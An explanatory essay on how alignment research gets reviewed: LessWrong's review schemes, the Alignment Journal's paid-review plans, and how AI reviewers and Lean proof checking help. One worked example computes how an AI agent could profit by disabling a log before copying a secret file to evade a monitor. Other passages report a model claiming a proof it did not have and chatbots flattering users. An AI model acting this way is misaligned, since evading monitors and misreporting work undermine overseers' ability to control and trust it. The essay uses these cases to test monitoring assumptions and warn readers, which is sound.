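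Votes alone can't do this for an old post. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* was five weeks old when Murphy wrote about it. With Hacker News's constants in the ranking formula, a post of that age would need about 32,000 karma to rank level with a 12-hour-old post that has 20. The commenter therefore suggested adding a separate term to the formula that would jump when someone flagged the post and shrink as comments arrived.

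Another suggestion was to limit each author to two or three flagged posts, since authors might otherwise flag everything they wrote. Comments on a flagged post could also earn double karma, with the extra deducted from the author's own karma. The reward would probably have been too small to matter, because comments on little-read posts get few votes. A commenter who earned three points would get only three more. New authors, who most need readers, also have the least karma to give away.

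LessWrong doesn't seem to have built the flag, the renewals or the bounty. Its recommendation engine brings back old posts, but it chooses them by predicting what a user will like and doesn't favour posts that lack comments.

### The annual review and the editor on call

Each winter, LessWrong holds a review in which users nominate posts from an earlier year, review them and vote on the best. Of the 4,826 posts written in 2024, users nominated 671, and 196 (about 4% of the year's posts) got at least one review and a positive vote total, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*. The previous year's figure was 209 of 6,264, or about 3%, and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports that exactly 100 people wrote reviews.

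These reviews come late. LessWrong published the results for 2024 on 7 February 2026, more than 13 months after the last eligible post. The delay helps voters see which ideas lasted, but an author on a one-year grant may have moved on to other work by then. Somebody also has to remember a post to nominate it, which is unlikely if few people read it.

The quality of the reviews varies, and many come from the authors themselves. In one round of prizes for reviews of 2022 posts, six of the ten prizes, worth $50 to $200 each, went to people reviewing their own work. A self-review can be useful, since authors often know where an old argument has failed, but it doesn't provide an outside opinion. Experts do sometimes review other people's technical posts. Neel Nanda won $100 in the same round for reviewing one on interpretability.

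Authors can get help much sooner from LessWrong's feedback service. Justis explained in *PSA* (2025) that anyone with at least 100 karma can press a button in the post editor and chat with a professional editor, usually getting comments within about a day. The service is free to authors because LessWrong pays for it. They can ask for anything from typo corrections to a check on whether the argument makes sense, and can send in a whole series of posts. According to *You can get feedback on ideas and external drafts too*, they can also ask about an idea they haven't written up or a draft in an outside document.

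Justis has edited writing in this community for about a decade and can follow most technical drafts. In a comment under *It could be useful if someone ran a copyediting service*, Justis said the service covered 32 posts in one busy month. One author said it made their writing 10% clearer, mainly by constantly reminding them to say what "this" and "that" referred to. An editor like this could have told Joseph Van Name to put the purpose of his method first. But a general editor probably can't tell whether an infra-Bayesian lemma is true, and a first-time author doesn't have the 100 karma needed to use the service.

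### From a conference to a paid journal

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Jess Riedel first organised a conference, ILIAD, because they thought academic venues were a poor fit for mathematical and long-term alignment research. About 120 people attended it in Berkeley in August 2024. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, 2025) describes what happened when they tried to review and publish the papers.

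The organisers of the ILIAD proceedings got enough good submissions, which had been their main worry, and published nine. But the process took more than eight months, and they thought it should take two at most. They asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random. This produced reviews, but often from people working outside their expertise. *Proceedings of ILIAD* acknowledges that the organisers also lacked experience with reviewing and struggled to apply a consistent standard.

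The organisers of ODYSSEY, the second conference in the series, held in August 2025, offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a reviewer abstract, a short public guide to what the paper contributes, what its caveats are and who should read it. The Alignment Journal later put the cost at about $850 per paper, based on 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each, plus the abstract.

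Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors after the conference. The organisers couldn't tell whether the first reports were prompt because of the money or the conference deadline. When they described the trial in April 2026, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme. The trial also had no unpaid group for comparison. It therefore shows that people will review alignment papers when promised payment, but not how much the promise improves their reviews.

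The reviewer abstracts are easier to assess, because three are public. Demski had submitted a paper on whether agents that follow updateless decision theory would ever want to rewrite themselves to follow a different theory. Daniel Herrmann explains in his abstract that the paper defines a fair decision problem as one that can penalise an agent only for its pattern of decisions, then gives conditions under which the agent would never strictly prefer to modify itself. He warns that the notation is dense, the assumptions are strong, and anyone hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. He recommends the paper to people interested in updateless decision theory or in how to compare decision theories.

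Another reviewer described a theorem about random neural networks as a fairly straightforward extension of known results, but a useful one. Readers who can't tell a new idea from an old idea in unfamiliar notation need this kind of remark. The third reviewer complained that a paper on general intelligence had too much algebra and too little intuition, and that it didn't explain why its most surprising effect occurred.

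The instructions encouraged this. Reviewers were asked to write 150 to 500 words and to describe a deficiency explicitly instead of just calling something weak. Authors could ask for changes to the wording. The organisers had feared this would lead to arguments, but there were very few. None of the three reviewers wrote whether they had checked every step of the proofs, so a good abstract can help someone decide what to read, but it doesn't guarantee that the theorem is true.

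### The Alignment Journal's plans

Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal in March 2026. They argued that feedback on forums is extremely uneven and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. They gave no figures, but the error in Wentworth and Lorell's resampling proof, which went unnoticed for about six weeks, is consistent with their argument. However, the two forum users who found it were unpaid and were not reviewing for a journal.

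The journal started with foundational research, such as theories of agents, safety proofs and the theory behind interpretability. Its managing editors want work that needs more rigorous review than a blog post gets, but a machine-learning conference might reject because it doesn't improve a benchmark score.

In a survey cited by the Alignment Journal, 75% of editors said the hardest part of their job was finding reviewers and getting them to accept. The journal is building software to suggest reviewers. Its managing editors also plan to let authors suggest some, though editors would normally invite at most one of these. They also want to announce each paper publicly once it has passed a first check, so that interested researchers can volunteer. This could keep an advantage of forums, where people read what interests them, while an editor selects only qualified reviewers.

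Reviewers and authors would discuss the paper privately. The reviewers would stay anonymous until the paper was accepted, and the journal would then publish their names by default. Shah had said that writing for a mixed public audience could make a review ten times as much work. Under this plan, only the reviewer abstract would have to suit outsiders.

### What a reviewer would earn

In April 2026, the managing editors suggested paying $100 per review plus $20 per page, excluding appendices. A review that an editor judged excellent would earn double. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

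For a standard review of a 20-page paper delivered in three weeks, the calculation is

$100 + (20 × $20) + $100 = $600

An excellent review of the same paper in two weeks, with the reviewer abstract, would earn $1,000 + $200 + $300, or $1,500.

This is generous compared with normal academic reviewing, but less so for papers with long appendices. Suppose the 20 pages come with a 40-page appendix of proofs. A reviewer who spends 12 hours on the main text earns $50 an hour. If she spends another 18 hours on the proofs, the fee is still $600, so she earns $20 an hour. Counting the appendix at the normal rate would raise the fee to $1,400. The managing editors said they might set rules for the effective length of papers with long appendices, and mathematical papers would need such rules.

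The speed bonus has a similar effect. A reviewer who sends a standard report after one week earns $800, while one who takes all four weeks earns $500, or $1,000 if the editor considers the report excellent. So careful checking pays more only if the editor can recognise it.

The managing editors thought a total cost averaging about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable. They estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, so reviewing would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost. Reviewing all 345 of LessWrong's Agent Foundations posts would cost just over $1 million at the journal's rate, or about $290,000 at ODYSSEY's. At 2.5 reviews per post, this would take about 860 reviews, or 17 for each of 50 qualified people, so a funder might find it harder to recruit enough reviewers than to raise the money.

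### Where the journal stood in late 2026

The Alignment Journal's managing editors said in March that submissions would open in April at the earliest. By late summer, the journal was inviting submissions only of selected papers, though others could email to request an invitation. It planned to open to everyone in October, but there doesn't seem to be any public confirmation that it did. Nor does it seem to have published figures on submissions, acceptances or turnaround by early December. Its founders hope to eventually cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, but didn't expect to manage that at first.

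The journal had recruited eight senior editors, including Vanessa Kosoy, and secured philanthropic funding for its first year. It also intends to meet the criteria for diamond open access, which forbid publication fees and require a journal to consider authors regardless of affiliation.

An unaffiliated author still can't just submit a forum post, because the journal requires every paper to appear first in a standard preprint repository. One of these, arXiv, generally requires newcomers to get an endorsement from an established author, which is harder for someone without colleagues. Authors also can't publish the same work in another journal or conference. Because the journal announces papers before it reviews them, people will be able to work out which ones it rejected or their authors withdrew, and an unknown author has less of a reputation to offset this.

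The journal's scope excludes a lot of technical work. A submission needs a claim that would still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Theorems and counterexamples to published guarantees qualify, so Gillen and Harwood's result would fit. Editors normally reject interpretability papers that report findings from a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Many of the experiments on LessWrong would probably not qualify. The journal doesn't yet plan to publish replications either.

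To be accepted, a paper must be correct, offer insight, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Under the last criterion, a correct but modest lemma that nobody urgently needs would be rejected. That criterion also brings disputes about research priorities into the review, though the word "some" may let through a paper that only one school of thought cares about.

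### Objections to paid peer review

Paying reviewers creates conflicts of interest. Editors decide which reviews are excellent, so they could reward their friends. Reviewers may suspect that favourable reports earn more, and outsiders may see the fees as another way for researchers to pocket charitable money. The managing editors acknowledged these risks and said they would change or drop the payments if the payments did harm. Some good reviewers can't accept money at all, including many government employees and foreign students on certain visas. They could direct their fee to charity, but this is a weaker incentive.

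Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field, even when no money is involved. Marcus Ogren's post on non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism presents the kind of theory the journal might cover. Kosoy would understand it better than almost anyone, but it modifies her own theory, so she would have a stake in the decision if she handled it. If she stepped aside, the journal would lose its most obvious expert.

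One commenter on the announcement asked what would happen if AI companies offered support and expected the journal to raise the prestige of publishing capability evaluations, which test what models can do. A managing editor answered that company money would not be worth the risk of bias, but that the journal would consider personal donations from current or former employees.

Others worried about weak submissions, particularly machine-written ones. A commenter suggested that authors pay a deposit large enough to pay reviewers if the paper proved worthless. To avoid trouble with universities, the commenter then proposed asking only independent researchers for it. This might deter bad papers, but it would charge the authors who have the least money and the fewest other sources of feedback. A managing editor cited *Quantum*, a physics journal that charges about $700 to publish but readily waives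 the fee. It apparently hasn't been overrun, because its editors reject bad papers before reviewers see them. In comments on the April plan, the Alignment Journal said it expected to screen submissions by hand at first, and left open how soon it would need automated help.

Peer review may not give authors deep feedback. One physicist on LessWrong had published several papers, and the only useful comment from a reviewer had been about a typo in an equation. The other comments were about whether the paper should be published. The physicist later became more optimistic, partly because people might put more effort into a review they were asked to write than into comments on a public post. Shimi had had better experiences and thought that good reviews could improve research dramatically. Both views are based on personal experience, and the quality of a review probably depends more on how well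 the reviewer suits the paper than on whether it is called peer review.

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research in economics and related fields, has completed more than 55 sets of evaluations and reports that its work has influenced methods and funding considerations at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. This is somewhat encouraging, but economics has many more qualified reviewers than infra-Bayesianism, so The Unjournal's record is weak evidence that the same approach can cover the most specialised alignment theories.

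### Which posts still have no reader

| Scheme | Who reads | Why they read | How fast | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 volunteer project | Three researchers | To learn how to review | No set deadline | All but two posts |
| LessWrong's annual review | Users who remember a post | Interest, sometimes a prize | Often over a year | About 96% of 2024's posts |
| Feedback service | A professional editor | LessWrong pays | About a day | Authors under 100 karma, expert checking |
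| First ILIAD proceedings | Other authors, chosen at random | They submitted a paper | Over eight months | Work outside the conference |
| ODYSSEY | Paid reviewers | Up to $500 each | Prompt reports, slow replies | Work outside the conference |
| Alignment Journal | Matched, paid reviewers | Fees and interest | About a month is the goal | Rough ideas, most experiments |

The fastest scheme offers the least expertise, and those with expert reviewers mostly review finished papers, though authors often need help much earlier. Suppose a newcomer with 30 karma has a new definition of agency and isn't sure that it excludes thermostats. A ten-minute conversation with a specialist might save months of work, but the newcomer has too little karma to use the feedback service and no paper to send to the journal. The annual review would come too late, even if someone nominated the post. The "needs feedback"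 flag would suit this author best of all these ideas, but LessWrong doesn't seem to have built it.

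## What AI reviewers and proof checkers can and cannot supply

A newcomer with 30 karma and an unfinished definition of agency can't use LessWrong's feedback service, but can show the definition to an AI model and get a reply within minutes. An author may want answers to six questions, and machines handle some of them much better than others.

| Question | What a machine can do | What it leaves open |
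|---|---|---|
| Is the proof correct? | Check every step | Whether the formal statement is the one the author meant |
| Is the experiment sound? | Find wrong numbers and contradictions | What the author left out |
| Is the result new? | Search for earlier versions under other names | Whether the search missed one |
| Are the definitions right? | Try them on edge cases | Whether they capture the intended idea |
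| Does it matter for alignment? | List arguments for and against | Which arguments should win |
| Who will build on it? | Suggest people to ask | Whether any of them will |

### The return of a failed theorem

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

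In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell used their flawed resampling result to prove a larger theorem in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. A reader illustrated the theorem with an example in which the temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose that once you know the temperature, looking at the mirror barely helps you guess whether you have goose pimples, and that you can learn almost as much about the temperature from either the mirror or your skin as from both. According to the theorem, there must also be a variable that you can nearly always determine from either one alone. In this case, it would be roughly whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror.

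Wentworth and Lorell had spent most of four months on the problem and had offered a bounty for a solution. Readers congratulated them. About two months later, Gillen and Harwood's counterexample refuted this proof too.

Lean would have rejected the resampling proof, because one of its steps doesn't follow. In August 2026, Lorell posted a new Lean proof of the larger theorem, after spending about a month getting AI models to write it. The new proof shows that the errors grow by a factor of at most 1,771, compared with the 9 claimed in the old proof, but Lean has checked it. Lorell hadn't gone through the new proof carefully and considered it too ugly to write out in prose.

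Another researcher had spent about two weeks trying to get Anthropic's model Fable to prove the same thing. The model reported success, but when the researcher asked for a Lean version, it kept finding and fixing flaws in its proof until the researcher gave up. A model's claim to have a proof is therefore much weaker evidence than a proof that Lean accepts.

AI models can now do much harder mathematics than most forum lemmas require. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that such results make Lean more important, because experts won't be able to keep up with machine-written arguments. With Lean, they only have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant.

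### A correct proof of the wrong statement

That check can be harder than it sounds. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the textbook theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (here, roughly, a closed and bounded one) reaches a maximum. One Lean version omits the requirement that the set isn't empty, which makes the statement false, so Lean will never accept a proof of it. A more dangerous version states only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. The point itself satisfies this, so Lean accepts a trivial proof, and the author gets a certificate for a useless statement instead of the intended theorem.

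*Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists other ways for a file to pass without containing the theorem. The file can be empty, define a difficult concept as "true", or prove only half of an "if and only if".

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Their own system, which could see Lean's error messages, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers checked the 67 rejected translations and confirmed that 54 were wrong. The error messages were part of the problem, because a model can remove an error by changing the theorem.

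Newer models do far better. The judges rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review, also by AI models, found only four real mistranslations among them. But textbook statements mostly use standard concepts. Someone with a new theory of agency also has to translate the definitions and has no standard version to compare them with.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that separates the two checks. Ordinary software checks whether the Lean proof is complete, and a language model judges whether the statement matches the paper. The model may misjudge the match, but it can't mark an unproved result as proved. Lorell's theorem got a stronger check, because one reader had written the same conjecture in Lean without AI before Lorell posted, and the new proof also worked for that version. The reader had seen models add assumptions that made the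 task easier.

### What AI reviewers find

An author can ask a model to review experiments and any proofs that aren't in Lean. Researchers measure how good these reviews are by planting errors in real papers and counting how many the models find.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half on astrophysics and half on machine learning. With 978 lines of instructions, GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors in the machine-learning papers, including 91% of the mathematical ones. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 64%, Claude Opus 4.7 found 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11%. Stronger models have come out since, but an author who types a quick request may still get a much weaker review than the model could give.

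The mathematical objections were also the least reliable. On machine-learning papers without planted errors, Zubeldia and colleagues judged 67% of them false, compared with 30% in astrophysics. Only 3% of general objections were false. An author who gets three mathematical objections may spend an evening learning that two are wrong, and a self-taught author might "correct" a step that was right. The 67% is uncertain because the team used its own software to judge these objections.

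*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers reported all their measures. This is a serious weakness for experimental forum posts, because if an author runs ten experiments and describes only the best one, the post may contain no visible mistake.

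Litvak also tested Refine.ink, a paid reviewing service. According to the Alignment Journal, its reports cost $30 to $50 per paper, take about 30 minutes, and are generally considered much better than those from standard chatbots. In Litvak's test, it found 57 errors at about $50 a paper, while GPT-5.5 found 71 at about 30 cents a paper. But of the systems tested, Refine.ink found the most errors that all the others missed, so it may be worth paying for as a second reader. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and the results might be different for mathematics.

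### Comparisons with human reviewers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On average, 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the paper's best human reviewer. But GPT-5.2 made more incorrect criticisms. It was also limited to five points per paper, and the best human reviewers supplied about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards.

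A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer made, roughly as many as another human did. Criticisms from different AI reviewers matched in 21% of comparisons, against 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Asking several models still helps, as Litvak's combined results show, but three models are likely to repeat each other more than three people would.

The largest trial was at AAAI-26, an AI conference that gave each of its 22,977 submissions one AI review. In 5,834 survey responses, summarised by the Alignment Journal, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest advantage in finding technical errors. They most often complained that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) also reports that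 the system misread some equations and tables, which would matter more for a post that is mostly equations.

### Praise from a chatbot

An author can also get a favourable review by talking to the same chatbot for long enough. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a 2025 guide by the LessWrong user eggsyntax, is for people whose chatbot has told them they have made a major discovery. They typically haven't published in the field, and their theory combines several subjects and uses many new terms. The chatbot may also have told them that their doubts confirm the theory. Another warning sign is that experts don't reply, though that also happens to authors of sound mathematical posts.

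eggsyntax advises authors to give the work to a different model with its memory turned off, and to ask for a critical analysis without saying whose work it is. They should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. They shouldn't take the criticism back to the first chatbot, which may persuade them that it is wrong. The guide offers no advice on pure mathematics, but Lean can help there, because flattery can't get a false step past the kernel. It won't stop a chatbot from exaggerating the importance of a true theorem.

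One person found the guide while absorbed in such a project and felt crushed and humiliated. They had thought the AI was only helping to organise their own reasoning. None of the experts they contacted had replied, and they thought this was probably because the experts were swamped with similar-looking nonsense. They eventually decided to prepare a paper for peer review, since reviewers would have to seriously try to evaluate it.

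Favourable scores from a fresh model are weak evidence of quality, either. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores, and described figures that the researchers hadn't provided. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites analyses of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, in which scores from fully AI-written reviews failed to separate good papers from bad ones. An author will learn more by asking the model to quote the exact line that is wrong and explain why.

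### Novelty, definitions and importance

A language model may be able to recognise an old idea in new notation. The Alignment Journal gives the example of two groups that work on the same problem but use different terms and never cite each other. Software that learns from citations would miss the connection, but a language model might notice it. If the model finds an earlier version of an author's result, the author can compare the two, but the result may still be old even if the model finds nothing.

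A newcomer who proposes a new definition of agency can ask a model to test it on a thermostat, a chess program and a company. The model may show that thermostats count as agents under the definition, but whether they should count depends on what the newcomer wants the definition for.

Even a good definition may not fit real systems. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two agents that make the same predictions about their surroundings, but may use different internal concepts, are guaranteed to have concepts that translate from one agent to the other. Lean can check their theorem, but only measurement can show whether a person and a neural network ever agree closely enough for it to apply.

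Judging whether a result is important is even harder to delegate to AI. *The Plan*, an update on the research behind natural latents, predicts that researchers will be limited mostly by their own understanding even if they hand some work to AI, because they need that understanding to tell real progress from worthless output. One person who worked on Lorell's theorem admitted spending a great many tokens on it despite not considering it particularly important for the wider research.

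### The Alignment Journal's tools

The Alignment Journal expects authors and reviewers to use whatever models they like, so it is concentrating on tools they can't easily replicate. The main exception is a system for screening new submissions, which would look for errors that an editor can confirm by reading a quoted paragraph or two. At first, only editors would see the results. If the system proves accurate, the journal may start returning flagged papers automatically. Authors could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any real problems. If mathematical objections stay as unreliable as in Zubeldia's test, authors would often have to answer false objections to correct theorems.

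The journal's software for suggesting reviewers will rely on language models. A model can draw on the public work of many researchers and connect ideas across fields, and an editor loses little by ignoring a bad suggestion. Unaffiliated authors can also use a model to find two or three people to contact, as long as they check that those people exist and wrote what the model attributes to them.

The journal may also pay for reports from a service such as Refine.ink. Reviewers would see such a report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence their first reading.

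### Asking people only about the assumption

Recall the imagined post about deterring an AI agent, where *g* is the agent's gain if nobody notices, *p* the chance that a monitor catches it, and *L* the penalty. After the comment about averages, the author wants a lemma that covers each action separately. In Lean, it could look like this:

```
theorem deterred (g p L : ℝ) (caught : 0 < p)
    (large : g * (1 - p) / p < L) :
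    (1 - p) * g - p * L < 0
```

If the monitor has some chance of catching an action and the penalty exceeds the threshold, the agent expects to lose by taking that action. The author asks a model to prove this and runs Lean on the proof. A second model, which hasn't seen the post, translates the formal statement back into English so that the author can compare it with the original.

The author also tries an example where *g* is 1 and *p* is 10%, which gives a threshold of 9. With a penalty of 10, the expected gain is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is negative, as it should be. The author then deletes the condition that *p* is above zero. Lean treats division by zero as zero, so the threshold for an action that the monitor never catches becomes zero, and the statement is false. Writing the lemma in Lean has therefore made it explicit that no penalty can deter such an action.

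The author can now put a narrow question in the post:

> Lean has checked the inequality, so you don't need to. The inequality assumes that the monitor's chance of catching an action doesn't depend on what the agent did earlier. Is that true of the monitors you've worked with?

An engineer replies that it wouldn't. Suppose the penalty is 2. Copying a secret file gains the agent 1, and the monitor catches it half the time, so the expected gain is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Switching off a log gains nothing, and the monitor catches it 10% of the time, so the expected gain is −0.2. By the lemma, the penalty deters both actions. But with the log off, the monitor catches the copying only 5% of the time, and the expected gain from copying rises to 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. If getting caught at the first step ends the attempt, the expected gain from trying both is

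(0.9 × 0.85) − (0.1 × 2) = 0.565

The agent therefore has a reason to do both. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover this monitor. The engineer could point this out without knowing Lean or reading a proof.

### Whether people still comment

In the earlier invented example, 20 of the 200 people who opened a mathematical post followed it to the end, and one commented. If the author asks only about a plainly stated assumption, perhaps 80 of the 200 can follow. If they are just as willing to reply, the expected number of comments rises from one to four, and the chance of getting none falls from 37% to about 2%. But some readers may feel that the machine has already done the reviewing. If that makes people with something to add only a quarter as likely to comment, the expected number falls back to one.

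Nobody seems to have compared the comments on machine-checked posts with those on other technical posts. In the closest example, Lorell's, the flawed resampling post had two comments after about a month, while the new Lean proof got a long discussion. Readers, most of them working with AI models, cut the constant from 1,771 to 698, then 517, then 96, and then below 7. One also showed that it must be greater than 2. But Lorell and Wentworth were well known, the problem had once carried a bounty, and readers had a specific number to improve, so an unknown author's machine-checked lemma might still get no comments.

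Few people in that discussion seem to have studied the original 1,771 proof. Several read the formal statement and definitions, and one pointed out that if those were right, readers only had to trust Lean's kernel. So they left checking the proof to Lean and discussed better bounds and stronger versions of the theorem.

That saves work, but readers who skip a proof may miss what it could teach them. One reader asked why the theorem seemed to have no common-sense proof, and Lorell had no idea. Another promised that once somebody got the constant low enough, they would spend as long as it took to understand the proof.
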